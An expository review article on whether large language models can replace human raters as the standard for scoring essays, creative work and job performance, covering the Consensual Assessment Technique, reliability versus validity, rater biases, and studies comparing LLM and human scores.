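# Can large language models replace human raters as the standard for judging written performance and creativity?

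## Human ratings as the standard for judging text

Unlike a multiple-choice test, an essay, a work report, a short story or a list of unusual uses for a brick has no answer key, so researchers in education, psychology and management have usually relied on human raters to score such texts. Several raters score each text independently, and the mean or majority of their scores, called the consensus rating, becomes the text's score. When researchers treat that score as correct and check other scores against it, they call it the ground truth. Many researchers now use a large language model (LLM), a program such as GPT or Claude that produces text in reply to a written instruction, to rate the texts instead. Whether its scores can replace human scores depends partly on how good the human scores were.

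A request for a story has no answer key because, unlike a sum, it has many good answers, and nobody can list in advance the features that make them good. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, compare creativity with physical attractiveness, arguing that observers must be looking for certain features, but that their choice of features is subjective and depends on their time and place. Prize committees have no answer key either. Baer and McKool (2014) note in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* that the people who award Nobel Prizes ask experts instead of filling in checklists.

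A single expert's opinion is still a poor standard, because every rater brings some error as well as information about the text. Dumas, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?*, point out that this holds for domain experts, trained students and people paid to rate online. If raters work separately, averaging their ratings partly cancels their individual errors, but not the errors they all share. This reasoning also assumes that there is a true rating for the average to approach. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) makes that assumption explicit and attributes raters' errors to fatigue, misread guidelines or the distraction of bad handwriting.

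In practice, researchers readily treat an average of human ratings as the truth. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) used students' solutions to engineering and social problems. At least three raters with engineering training had scored each solution for originality from 1 to 5. The researchers combined those scores statistically and took the result as the ground truth. Originality is the construct here, the quality that the rating is supposed to capture.

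### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Creativity researchers have a standard procedure for rating creative work, the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT), which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. Participants first complete the same open-ended task. In the collage studies that Hennessey and colleagues describe, they get cardboard, glue, coloured paper and about fifteen minutes to make a design that "makes them feel silly". For poems, researchers often supply the first line, which makes the results easier to compare.

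Researchers who use the technique disagree about who should judge. Hennessey and colleagues require only that judges know the domain well enough to have formed some implicit criteria. By that standard, children and adults of many backgrounds can judge paper collages, but far fewer people can judge work in physics or programming. Baer and McKool want experts, and warn against using novices to save money. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), who reviewed the method in *A Scattered CAT*, found that researchers accepted judges with anything from three years of engineering coursework to eight years of professional design work. They also describe a compromise, the "quasi-expert", often a graduate student. In one pair of studies, quasi-experts were good substitutes for experts on a writing task but not on an engineering design task. The usual advice is to recruit five to ten judges, although one team had two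 judges rate 439 designs.

The judges then work alone. They get no training, definition of creativity or list of criteria, and nobody asks them to defend a score. This is deliberate. Judges trained to apply one definition will tend to agree because of the training, so their agreement reveals little about the works. Each judge also sees the works in a different random order. If they all followed the same order, they could get bored at the same point, and the effect on their scores could be mistaken for agreement.

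Judges rate the works against one another, not against the masterpieces of the field, and use the full scale, which commonly has five or six points. An average poem in a weak batch will therefore score near the top, so scores from different panels are not comparable.

When researchers use a task for the first time, they also have the judges rate technical quality and aesthetic appeal, to see whether the creativity ratings measure something different. Baer and McKool report that in one of Amabile's collage studies, creativity ratings correlated .81 with novel use of materials, .13 with technical goodness and −.26 with neatness (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation).

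The researchers then check whether the judges agree, usually by computing Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that is higher when the judges' scores rise and fall together and when there are more judges. The customary minimum is .70, and expert panels typically reach .70 to .90. Alpha does not require identical scores, so a judge who is always two points harsher than the rest does not lower it. If alpha is high enough, the researchers average or add up each work's ratings to get its creativity score.

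### Raters who agree and are wrong

The agreement check measures reliability, which is how consistent scores are across raters, occasions or items. Validity, by contrast, is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct for a given use.

Suppose three teachers score four stories for originality on a scale from 1 to 5. They agree perfectly, each giving a 5 to an odd story about a lighthouse and a 2 to each of the others. But the student copied the lighthouse story from a magazine that none of the teachers has read, so all three are wrong about its originality. A fourth teacher would probably make the same mistake. Someone could catch it by comparing the story with the magazine, which serves as an external criterion, a measure independent of the raters' opinions that can be used to check their ratings.

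*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) compared creativity ratings of 205 short science-fiction poems, each of which a college student had written in ten minutes. The raters were ten published poets and 106 other students. Alpha, the usual check on a panel's consistency, was .94 for the students and .83 for the poets, so the students were the better panel by that measure. Yet the two panels' average scores correlated at only .22, so they shared less than 5% of their variance. Alpha also rises with the number of raters. Adjusted to ten raters per panel, it was .58 for the students and .80 for the poets.

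The students' ratings were wrong only if the poets' ratings are the standard. The numbers show that two groups can each look consistent while rewarding different things, and alpha does not detect this. Haiying Long and Jue Wang reviewed 84 studies that used subjective ratings of creativity. Most concentrated on the consistency of the judges, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid* (2022), and Long and Wang caution that consistency does not establish validity. Hennessey and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a work as creative if suitable judges agree that it is. A similar definition is harder to accept for job performance, where sales or output can contradict the judges' ratings.

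### Rating errors and the cost of ratings

Some errors turn up so regularly that they have names. The guest editorial *Rater effects* describes three that matter for written work and job performance:

- Leniency is scoring consistently too high; its opposite is severity.
- Central tendency is keeping to the middle of the scale.
- Halo is letting one general impression colour the ratings of separate qualities, so that a fluent essay also gets high marks for its evidence.

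Workplace ratings clearly show the first two. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, compiled the distributions of five-point performance ratings from published studies of firms. Supervisors rarely gave the two lowest grades, and the most common grade was the midpoint or the one above it. Supervisors are partly being kind rather than misjudging the work. In an experiment that Rilke and Sliwka reanalyse, people rated much more leniently when they knew that the rating decided a worker's bonus. Pooling ratings often can't help, because in most firms only one supervisor knows the employee's work.

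Good panels also take a lot of time from experts, who are scarce and busy, and the work is dull. Cseh and Jeffries estimate that each judge in one data set made about 3,564 ratings, and they cite a team that settled for a three-point scale because its reviewers had hundreds of ideas to rate. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (2025) draws on 49,391 answers to the alternate uses task, in which people think up uncommon uses for everyday objects. At least two people scored each answer, which makes nearly 100,000 human judgments.

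### What an LLM rater does

An LLM rater is a large language model prompted to score a text or an item. Machine-learning papers call it an "LLM judge". The prompt contains the text, the construct, the scale and often a rubric, which describes what deserves a high or low score. The model replies with a number, and a script stores it and moves on to the next text.

In the German project, the script inserted each object and answer into a fixed prompt that defined a creative idea as both novel and effective. GPT-4 scored each answer from 10 to 50, and the researchers rescaled the scores to 1–5 for comparison with human ratings. Unlike raters in the CAT, GPT-4 worked from an explicit definition and received one answer at a time rather than a batch to compare. The human raters had also received training and a definition, so the comparison was reasonably even, but their scores were not strictly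 CAT scores.

Researchers can also give the model scored examples. Laverghetta and colleagues ran their LLM raters with and without three example solutions that had already been scored 1, 3 and 5. Others fine-tune a model, which means training it further on existing human ratings. OCSAI, one of the scorers in the German project, was fine-tuned on 27,000 human-rated answers. Its scores tracked the German raters' scores more closely than did those of GPT-4, which had no such training. CLAUS, another fine-tuned scorer, did worse than both. A fine-tuned scorer saves labour on new texts but still depends on earlier human ratings.

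The same prompt can produce different scores on different runs because LLMs normally choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Laverghetta and colleagues set it to zero and still warn that the scores may vary. The usual remedy is to average the scores from several runs, which reduces the noise. But the runs all come from one model with the same tendencies, so averaging them is closer to asking one judge on several days than to asking a panel of judges.

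LLMs can share human raters' habits, including leniency. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies and to give the worst fifth a 1. It gave a 1 to only 0.2% of them, or 0.8% when it rated five executives per prompt. They suspect that the model had absorbed the flattering tone in which people write about business leaders. When they instead gave it noisy but objective data on how workers had performed a task, it was far more accurate than human raters who had the same information, and it showed no leniency. Essays and stories seldom come with such data, so the executive ratings are probably the better guide to how an LLM will judge them.

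### Three uses

Most of the work described so far concerns people's own writing and performance, such as student essays, job applications, and answers on a creativity test. An inaccurate score affects the person being judged or distorts a finding about people.

AI developers also use LLM raters to score the output of AI models, for instance by picking the better of two chatbot answers. There is far more of this text than human panels could handle. The rater may be scoring text written by itself or a closely related model, and it may favour that text, a bias researchers call self-preference.

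The third use is in psychology. Before a new questionnaire goes out, experts traditionally judge its content validity, which is how well its items match and cover the construct it is meant to measure. For a scale of extraversion, they judge whether "I enjoy crowded parties" belongs and whether the items together cover what extraversion means. An LLM can make these judgments too. This task differs from judging a poem because the text is one sentence and the construct usually has a written definition, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

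### Prediction, replacement and the standard itself

People who ask whether LLMs can rate text may mean any of three questions, and evidence about one is often used to answer another.

Researchers test whether an LLM can predict human ratings by correlating its scores with a consensus rating. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* reviews studies in which fine-tuned scorers have reached correlations of .70 or even .80 on single answers in creativity tests. Because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation, a model can do this well and still score everything a point too high.

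Whether an LLM can replace one rater on a panel depends on how it compares with an individual person. A replacement test checks statistically whether the panel's ratings get worse when, for example, an LLM replaces one of five teachers. A good result does not justify replacing all five, because the other four teachers can still outvote the model. Replacing them with five copies of the same model would be even less justified, because the copies would make the same errors.

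Agreement with human raters, however high, cannot show whether an LLM's scores could replace theirs as the standard. As long as the human score is treated as correct, every disagreement counts as the model's error, including any case in which the model was right. Showing that an LLM is the better rater requires an external criterion, like the performance data in Rilke and Sliwka's experiment, and it is not obvious what that would be for a short story.

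Some researchers and organisations hold that LLM ratings can already replace human ones, at least where LLMs agree with human raters about as well as human raters agree with each other. Others hold that human judgment must remain the standard, because qualities such as creativity exist only in relation to the people who judge them. A middle view is that LLM ratings can be used on a large scale, but only after correction against a sample of human-rated texts.

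## The case for letting LLM ratings replace human ones

Researchers average several human ratings because they accept that any single rating is partly wrong. The case for replacing human raters builds on this. If a rating is only an estimate of a text's true score, it doesn't have to come from a person, and researchers should use the most accurate method they can afford. The alternative to an LLM is often one supervisor or two hurried graders, because nobody will pay for a panel of ten experts.

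### Systematic error and variance

An LLM's error in scoring a text has two parts. Systematic error is the average error over many ratings of the same text, for example because the LLM overrates long words. Variance measures how widely those ratings scatter around their average. Human error has the same two parts, except that the repeated ratings come from different raters of the same kind.

If b is the systematic error and V the variance, the expected squared error of one rating is b² + V. Averaging k ratings with independent random errors reduces only the variance term, giving b² + V/k.

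Suppose that human raters have no systematic error and a variance of 1.0, so that a typical rating misses the true score by about a point. An LLM misses systematically by half a point, which squares to 0.25, and its scores vary from run to run with a variance of 0.16. One run therefore has an expected squared error of 0.41. Averaging changes the two errors as follows:

| Ratings averaged | Squared error, people | Squared error, LLM runs |
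|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

One run of the LLM is more accurate than one person or the average of two people, but less accurate than the average of three. Extra runs never reduce the LLM's error below 0.25, which the average of four people matches and the average of five improves on. The same LLM can therefore be better than a teacher who would otherwise grade alone, but worse than a proper panel. Formal replacement tests, covered in a later section, make this kind of comparison with real ratings.

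The effect of a half-point error also depends on whether it goes in the same direction for every text. If the LLM scored every text half a point too high, the ranking would stay the same, and anyone who knew about the error could subtract it. If it scored half the texts half a point too high and the rest half a point too low, the squared error would still be 0.25, but some texts would swap places in the ranking, and subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't fix this.

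The example favours human raters by assuming their errors are independent. Raters with the same schooling may all overrate the same flourishes. If the errors of any two raters correlate at γ, the average of k ratings has an expected squared error of b² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k. With a γ of 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, a human panel's expected squared error never falls below 0.30, however many raters it has, and one run of the LLM beats the average of six people.

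This stronger version of the argument works only if there is a true score that exists apart from people's opinions. If a story's true creativity is instead the average rating that all suitable judges would give it, then judges drawn at random from that population have no shared error by definition, and a large enough panel will always be more accurate than an LLM with any systematic error. An LLM can still be more accurate than a small panel, and panels are usually small in practice.

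### Estimating what a group thinks

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument for judgments of toxic language. Researchers who collect these judgments usually want to know how a group of people would judge a comment on average. Neither a person nor an LLM can observe that average, so both have to estimate it. A person's experience as a member of the group helps only as far as it makes the estimate more accurate.

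Their main test used 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 American crowdworkers from the relevant group said whether they personally found it toxic, and the share who did served as the true value. Other people and several LLMs estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find the comment toxic. For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than a single person's estimate. The GPT estimates varied much less and had less systematic error. People tended to underestimate how many others would call a comment toxic.

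Amin and colleagues also compared the LLM with people who answered only for themselves. One LLM estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. Matching so few women doesn't require much accuracy, because a single yes or no reveals little about a percentage. Suppose that 60% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer counts as 1 or 0, so its expected squared error is 0.24. An LLM that guesses 35% is off by 25 percentage points, but its squared error is only 0.0625, about the same as for the average of four women's answers.

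One possible reason people are worse than an LLM at estimating a group's views is that their errors are more likely to compound. Amin and colleagues divide systematic error into a wrong picture of the group and a wrong translation of that picture into a number. An older person guessing how young people hear the slang word "slay" may think of too few young people, and may then also hear the word as violent. Two errors of 0.1 in the same direction give a squared error of 0.04, whereas separately they would contribute 0.01 each. An LLM's two errors may come from different stages of training and so be less likely to point the same way. People did worse when estimating the views of another gender, especially women estimating men's views, while the LLM's error stayed fairly stable. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

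Running one model repeatedly improved the estimates only slightly, as the formula predicts for a rater with little variance. Mixing models from different families helped a little more, but the best single model often beat the mixture. The choice of model could reverse the result, so a finding that LLMs beat people applies only to the models tested.

Making a model more consistent can also make it less accurate. Amin and colleagues compared raw models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The further training cut the variance roughly tenfold but generally increased the systematic error. Turning on a model's reasoning mode could also make its estimates worse. This may be because the models, judging by their written reasoning, shifted from estimating what people think to applying a definition of toxicity.

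The advantage also shrinks for narrow groups. On a second dataset of human safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the LLM's error rose steadily as the target group became more specific, and it was generally higher for less common groups. People were also better than most of the LLMs at predicting, comment by comment, how men's and non-binary people's views differed. Amin and colleagues add that some decisions need the participation of the people affected, however accurate an outside estimate is. They warn against extending their claim to aesthetic preference without testing it there.

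That warning matters for creative writing. If a poem's score is the average opinion of suitable judges, the estimation argument applies to it in principle. But published poets are a far smaller group than women or men, and their ratings had little in common with students' ratings in the study by Kaufman and colleagues. An LLM might estimate the average poet's opinion of a poem badly even if it estimates the average student's well. Only tests on creative work can settle this, and a later section covers them.

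### Work products and essays

*From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on written job performance. In two studies covering 744 pieces of knowledge work, it compares ratings from humans and five LLMs (GPT-4, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek v3) with the consensus of a separate panel of experts. The best LLM ratings correlated .62 with that consensus (38% shared variance), compared with .50 (25%) for the pooled human ratings.

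This comparison is fairer than most because the standard comes from a separate panel of outside experts, not from the human raters being compared with the LLM. It can therefore show that the LLM is better than those raters, at least at predicting what experts will say. The 2024 version of *From Text to Insight*, which tested only GPT-4, reported that the average of several GPT-4 ratings correlated strongly with pooled human ratings, which shows only that the two are similar.

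However, the criterion is still human opinion, so a correlation of .62 does not show that the LLM is better at recognising work that would serve a company well. If the experts and the LLM both prefer polished prose to sound advice, this raises the correlation without making either's ratings more accurate. Someone who accepts the experts as the standard can use this result to justify replacing ordinary raters with an LLM. It gives no reason to replace the experts, because the LLM and the ordinary raters were judged by how closely they agreed with them.

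The gap between .62 and .50 also depends on how many people's ratings were pooled. Suppose each person's ratings correlate .35 with the experts' and .30 with any other person's. The average of three people would then correlate .48 with the experts, the average of ten would correlate .58, and it would take about forty people to reach .62. If the raters disagreed more with one another, a smaller panel would be enough, because averaging would cancel more of their error. Li, Zhou and Xu draw a milder conclusion than one might expect from their numbers. They call LLMs "reliable supplements to human evaluation", whereas the 2024 version called GPT-4 a "reliable and even superior alternative to human raters".

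Results for student essays are less favourable. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLMs scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each LLM scored each essay at least three times. The scores were consistent across runs. A single run met the study's reliability criterion for nine of the models, and the other three needed two.

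The LLMs were not especially accurate. Two trained people had scored each English essay independently, and the typical difference between their scores serves as a benchmark. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best LLM was further from the human scores than the two raters were from each other. In the worst case, on a set with a 12-point range, the LLM's typical error was 3.54 points, while the raters typically differed by 1.88. On the fourth set, the best LLM's typical error was 2.63 points, slightly less than the 2.74-point difference between the raters.

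These raters had trained on a common rubric, so their scores varied far less than those in the worked example. An LLM's systematic error therefore matters more, and the case for replacing trained raters is weaker than the case for replacing casual ones. An advocate of replacement could reply that training teaches people to agree, and that two raters with the same training may share errors that the benchmark does not count. This is a fair point, but using it to support the LLM would require a standard other than the raters' scores.

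Sunkavalli also measured where the differences among the LLMs' ENEM scores came from. About 17% of the total variance came from some models being harsher than others, 14% from models disagreeing about particular essays, and only 8% from variation between runs of the same model on the same essay. Averaging repeated runs of one model reduces only the last of these. Averaging several models would reduce the other two as well, though not any error that all the models share. The 12 models came from the Claude, Nova, Llama and Qwen families, and stronger ones are now available, so the sizes of these errors may have changed.

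### Leniency, severity and halo

LLM scores vary little between runs, so the case for replacing human raters depends mostly on the LLMs' systematic errors. Rilke and Sliwka looked for such errors in job performance ratings. Their three studies used GPT-5-mini and progressed from a task with no clear standard to one with an objective standard.

In the first study, the model put almost no chief executives in the bottom fifth and only 3.4% in the next fifth. On a generic scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", it gave about 60% of them the middle grade. Defining each grade as one fifth of the group raised the average rating. Asking for several ratings at once spread the grades out more, but raised the average again.

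The prompt contained only the executive's name, the company's name and the rating scale, so GPT-5-mini was rating reputations it had learned in training. The study is good evidence that an LLM without a clear standard can be as lenient as a human supervisor, but it does not test how well an LLM judges a piece of work.

The second study did use texts, which were job applications of up to 200 words that GPT-5-mini wrote for three entry-level jobs. Each was written at a randomly chosen level of quality, from the bottom fifth to the top fifth. A separate instance of the same model then rated the applications without being given the intended level. When it rated them one at a time on the generic scale, it mostly gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3. When it rated five together on a scale that defined each grade as one of these fifths, it put about 20% of the applications in each grade. On the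 generic scale, rating five together instead of one at a time reduced the average distance between the rating and the intended quality from about 0.75 of a grade to 0.51.

Because the same model wrote and rated the applications, "quality" here means GPT-5-mini's own standard for a good application. The differences were also easy to see. One of the weak examples is a single run-on sentence from a graduate who has "used Excel a bit", while a strong one lists programming skills and a 15% improvement in forecasts. Detecting such differences is much easier than ranking real applicants who all sound competent. The study does support the practical point that an LLM spreads its grades more sensibly when it can compare texts and is told how many belong in each grade. The Consensual Assessment Technique likewise has judges rate works against one another.

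LLMs have also been generous in other tasks. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas with those of three LLMs given the same rubric. The LLMs' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and no model's ratings correlated above .35 with the experts' on any quality. Ratings that are nearly all the same are stable, but they don't help in choosing between ideas.

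*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar result for the written part of a Polish legal qualifying exam. LLM graders scored every answer higher than the human committee did, and barely distinguished much better answers from much worse ones. Their scores for style broadly matched the committee's, but their scores for the use of legal provisions and the logic of the argument were much higher. LLMs had also written the answers, so the higher scores may partly reflect a preference for LLM prose.

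On Sunkavalli's essays, however, the LLMs were mostly harsher than human raters. Eleven of the 12 LLMs gave the ENEM essays lower average scores than the human reference. The 12 averages ranged from 30 points above the reference to 189 below it on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On the English essays, all 11 models tested were harsher than the trained raters on every set. So LLM raters are not generally lenient. They may look for faults when given a detailed list of what a good essay needs and give praise when simply asked to rate a famous executive, but these studies did not test that explanation.

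The size of the error also changes when a developer updates its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same ENEM essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a school switched from one version to the other between two years, its scores would fall sharply even if its students wrote just as well. Human panels change too, but rarely all at once. An organisation that has shown one version to be a good replacement for human raters therefore has to check the next version too.

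The evidence on the halo effect is more favorable to LLMs. The 2024 version of *From Text to Insight* found that GPT-4 was prone to it, as people are. In the 2026 study, Li, Zhou and Xu found that GPT-4 was again more vulnerable, but newer models were barely susceptible.

Sunkavalli tested for halo by checking whether an LLM's sub-scores for separate qualities still rose and fell together after accounting for the essay's overall quality. When people and LLMs scored the same English essays on the same qualities, no LLM showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. An initial comparison had suggested that LLMs showed at least as much halo as trained people, but it compared LLM scores of Portuguese essays with human scores of English ones. Sunkavalli treats the question as open because the result depended so much on the method. Asking for each sub-score in a separate prompt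 roughly halved the halo measured in the cheaper models.

An LLM's background knowledge can create another kind of halo. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers had an LLM assess business models and added a sentence naming a backer. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk instead of an unknown person shifted the results by 12 to 13 percentage points. Famous names also impress people, and the simplest remedy for both human and LLM raters is to remove the names before the text is rated. Averaging more LLM runs will not help, because every run starts with the same knowledge.

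### Tasks with an objective standard

In their third study, Rilke and Sliwka could compare ratings with how well workers had actually performed a task. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which online workers typed out the text in hard-to-read images, on ten pages of ten images each. Other participants, acting as supervisors, saw how many images a worker had got right on one randomly chosen page, along with the average (42.5%) and spread for all workers. They then estimated the worker's percentage over all ten pages. Some supervisors knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini received the same information.

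One page is a small and noisy sample, so the best estimate of a worker's performance usually lies between the score on that page and the average for all workers. This estimate, called the Bayesian benchmark, is the performance to expect given the page score and what is known about workers in general. If a worker got 3 of the 10 images right, a rating of 30% would ignore the chance that the page was unusually hard. The formula that best fits GPT-5-mini's ratings gives this worker 20.2 + 0.525 × 30, or about 36%.

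GPT-5-mini's ratings stayed very close to the benchmark, whether or not the prompt mentioned a bonus. The page score accounted for more than 99% of the variance in its ratings, while the page score and the presence of a bonus together accounted for only 27% of the variance in human ratings. Rilke and Sliwka measured error as the distance between a rating and the worker's true percentage. After controlling for how misleading the page score was, GPT-5-mini's error was 8.9 points lower than people's without a bonus and 12.6 points lower with one.

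The human errors fit the earlier formula well. Without a bonus, people were about right on average, with a fitted rating of about 43% for a worker with an average page. But individual supervisors gave very different ratings to workers with the same page score. GPT-5-mini's advantage in this case came mainly from its low variance, and averaging many supervisors' ratings would have removed much of that advantage. With a bonus, people rated workers almost 10 points higher, and averaging more ratings would not have corrected that.

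The typing study is the clearest support for treating ratings as estimates, but it is weak evidence about judging writing. GPT-5-mini received a number and a summary of the other workers' results, and a simple formula could have produced nearly the same ratings. The study shows that an LLM can apply a known standard consistently, without raising ratings out of kindness. Rating an essay also requires judging how good the writing is, which the typing task did not involve.

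LLMs have also outperformed people at interpreting text when the right answer was a matter of fact. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could identify a politician's party from a single message on X (formerly Twitter). Across 11 countries, GPT-4 was more accurate than both experts and crowd workers, and in the United States it was right 93.4% of the time. It succeeded even on messages that relied on an unspoken reference. Answers were checked against the politician's actual party rather than expert opinion, so the test could show that GPT-4 was more accurate than the experts. There is no comparable fact against which to check a rating of an essay's quality.

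Judging another person's feelings from a text falls somewhere in between. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) used 1,200 descriptions of emotional events whose writers had also rated how they saw the event at the time. GPT-4 and human readers tried to reproduce those ratings from the text. GPT-4's typical error was 1.45 points and the readers' was 1.57. The readers' figure is an average of their individual errors, so GPT-4 beat a typical reader, but averaging the ratings of even two readers might have closed the gap. The writers' ratings are at least independent of the readers' opinions, although they also come from people, who may misremember or misjudge how they felt.

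The full case for replacement needs a study that tests judgments of writing quality against an objective criterion, and none of these does. The party study had texts and a factual criterion but asked for no judgment of quality. The typing study measured performance objectively but involved no writing. Li, Zhou and Xu tested judgments of written work, but against the opinions of experts. To show that an LLM judges writing better than experts do, researchers could have both rate something with a measurable result, such as fundraising letters, and see whose ratings better predicted the donations. Even if the LLM's ratings clearly did, that wouldn't settle whether it is the better judge of poems and stories, since few people would accept sales or donations as a measure of how original a poem is.

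## The case that human judgment must remain the reference

If sales and donations can't measure how original a poem is, perhaps only readers can judge it. Some researchers hold that a work is creative only if people agree that it is, so there is nothing else to check a score against. Others object that LLM raters are credible only because their scores match people's, that researchers have adopted them on weak evidence, or that a single LLM score hides real differences of opinion.

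### Creativity as agreement among suitable judges

Amabile's 1982 paper, as quoted by Cseh and Jeffries, defines a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", where appropriate observers are "those familiar with the domain". According to *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012), Amabile believed that objective criteria for creativity did not exist and perhaps never would, so judgments of it "can ultimately only be subjective". In a 1996 book, Amabile added that most researchers had been too quick to make the criteria objective.

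Under this definition, the judges' ratings determine how creative a product is rather than estimate some further quantity, so an LLM that disagreed with all of the judges would be wrong. Hennessey and colleagues treat agreement among suitable judges as equivalent to construct validity, and write that a product the judges agree is highly creative "can and must be accepted as such".

An auction works similarly. A painting's price is whatever the winning bidder pays. An appraiser can predict the price, perhaps better than any single bidder could, but is wrong if the painting sells for a different amount. Likewise, under the definition, an LLM cannot be more correct than all suitable judges together, but it can predict their verdict. That may be all a company or school needs, although someone still has to convene human panels to check the predictions.

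The argument would be weaker if an LLM could be a suitable observer, because its ratings would then help set the score. The wording of the definition allows this, since it requires only familiarity with the domain, and an LLM's training data can include more poems than any poet has read. But Amabile also called creativity "something that people can recognize when they see it", and she can hardly have had LLMs in mind in 1982.

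There is also a theoretical reason to exclude LLMs. Hennessey and colleagues draw on the view that creativity arises from a creator, a domain with its own rules and a field of experts who recognise the creator's work. Poets and editors form such a field because they decide what to publish, teach and imitate. Predicting those decisions does not make an LLM a member of the field. LLMs might become part of it if editors began to let them choose what to print, but that would be because literary practice had changed, not because LLMs had been shown to measure creativity well.

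The definition also requires observers to agree independently, and several runs of one LLM cannot meet this condition. Amabile originally calculated a panel's reliability as nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' ratings. Five people whose ratings correlate at .30 have a reliability of .68, just below the customary minimum of .70. Five runs of an LLM that correlate at .90 have a reliability of .98, but this shows only that the model is consistent with itself. Five different models would be somewhat more independent, but developers train them on much of the same text.

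Even researchers who accept the definition don't treat every agreed rating as final. In one experiment that Hennessey and colleagues describe, students rated collages by children and adults. One group learned the artists' true ages, another received false ages, and a third received none. Ratings were consistent within each group, but both groups given ages rated the collages higher than the third group did. Taken literally, the definition implies that the collages became more creative when judges were given ages for the artists. Hennessey and colleagues instead warn researchers to note what judges know or guess about age, as they would with any source of bias.

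The lighthouse story that a student copied from a magazine raises a similar problem. Besides defining creativity by agreement among judges, Amabile gave a conceptual definition, in which a creative product is a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task. The copied story is creative by the first definition, because the three teachers agreed that it was, but not by the second. A defender can reply that the teachers did not know the domain well enough, or that they would change their ratings if they saw the magazine. Either reply keeps human judgment as the reference but allows a fact to overturn a particular human score. An LLM that recognised the story could supply that fact even if its own rating did not count.

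A more serious difficulty is that researchers choose the panel. Kaufman (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, asks to whom a product must be new and appropriate, and doubts that novices are good judges. Hennessey and colleagues say judges should know at least as much as the people who made the work. But they also cite a study in which students and their peers saw clear differences in creativity among each student's three artworks, while professional artists did not.

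The best-qualified judges may barely agree with one another. In a 2001 study by the music researcher Maud Hickey, several groups rated short pieces composed by children. The three professional composers' ratings had almost nothing in common (an alpha of .04), while those of three general and choral music teachers reached .81. By the definition, the composers' ratings give the pieces no usable creativity score. A researcher could get one by using the teachers' ratings instead, but would then have chosen the standard partly because it produced agreement.

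None of this makes an LLM a better standard than people. But "human judgment" can mean that of poets, teachers or students, so researchers have to say whose judgment they want before testing whether an LLM predicts it.

### Circularity

The definitional argument is less convincing for qualities that don't depend on agreement, such as whether a report would help a client, but the circularity argument still applies to them. Researchers trust an LLM rater because its scores match human scores, so it seems odd to prefer the LLM when the two differ. Its record on familiar texts is also weak evidence of how well it will rate new kinds of text.

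*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in information retrieval, the study of search engines. Developers test a search engine by checking whether it lists relevant documents first. Human assessors traditionally decided which documents were relevant, but many developers now use an LLM instead.

Dietz and colleagues took the top 60 systems from a 2024 competition at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. They compared the systems' scores under human labels with their scores under labels from Umbrela, a tool that prompts an LLM to judge relevance. The two sets of scores ranked only about 8% of system pairs in a different order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.84.

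They then used Umbrela's labels to reorder each system's results and scored the new lists with both Umbrela's labels and human labels. The share of pairs on which the two sets of labels disagreed rose to 18%, and tau fell to 0.63 overall and 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

Reordering the results did improve them by human standards. Umbrela was therefore useful for building a search engine, but developers who had used it that way could no longer rely on it to evaluate the engine.

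The same thing can happen with writing. Suppose a job applicant writes ten versions of a cover letter and sends the one that an LLM rates highest. Suppose also that each rating is the sum of the letter's true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the chosen letter's rating will be about 2.2 points above the mean of all such letters, but its true quality will be only 1.1 points above. An employer who gets the same ratings from the same LLM will overrate the letter by 1.1 points on average, while a human panel whose errors are unrelated to the LLM's will not overrate it on average.

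The arithmetic would be the same if a friend chose the applicant's letter and then graded it for the employer. Circularity comes from using the same judge twice, whether human or LLM. The risk is greater with LLMs because thousands of employers can use the same model and every applicant can consult it beforehand.

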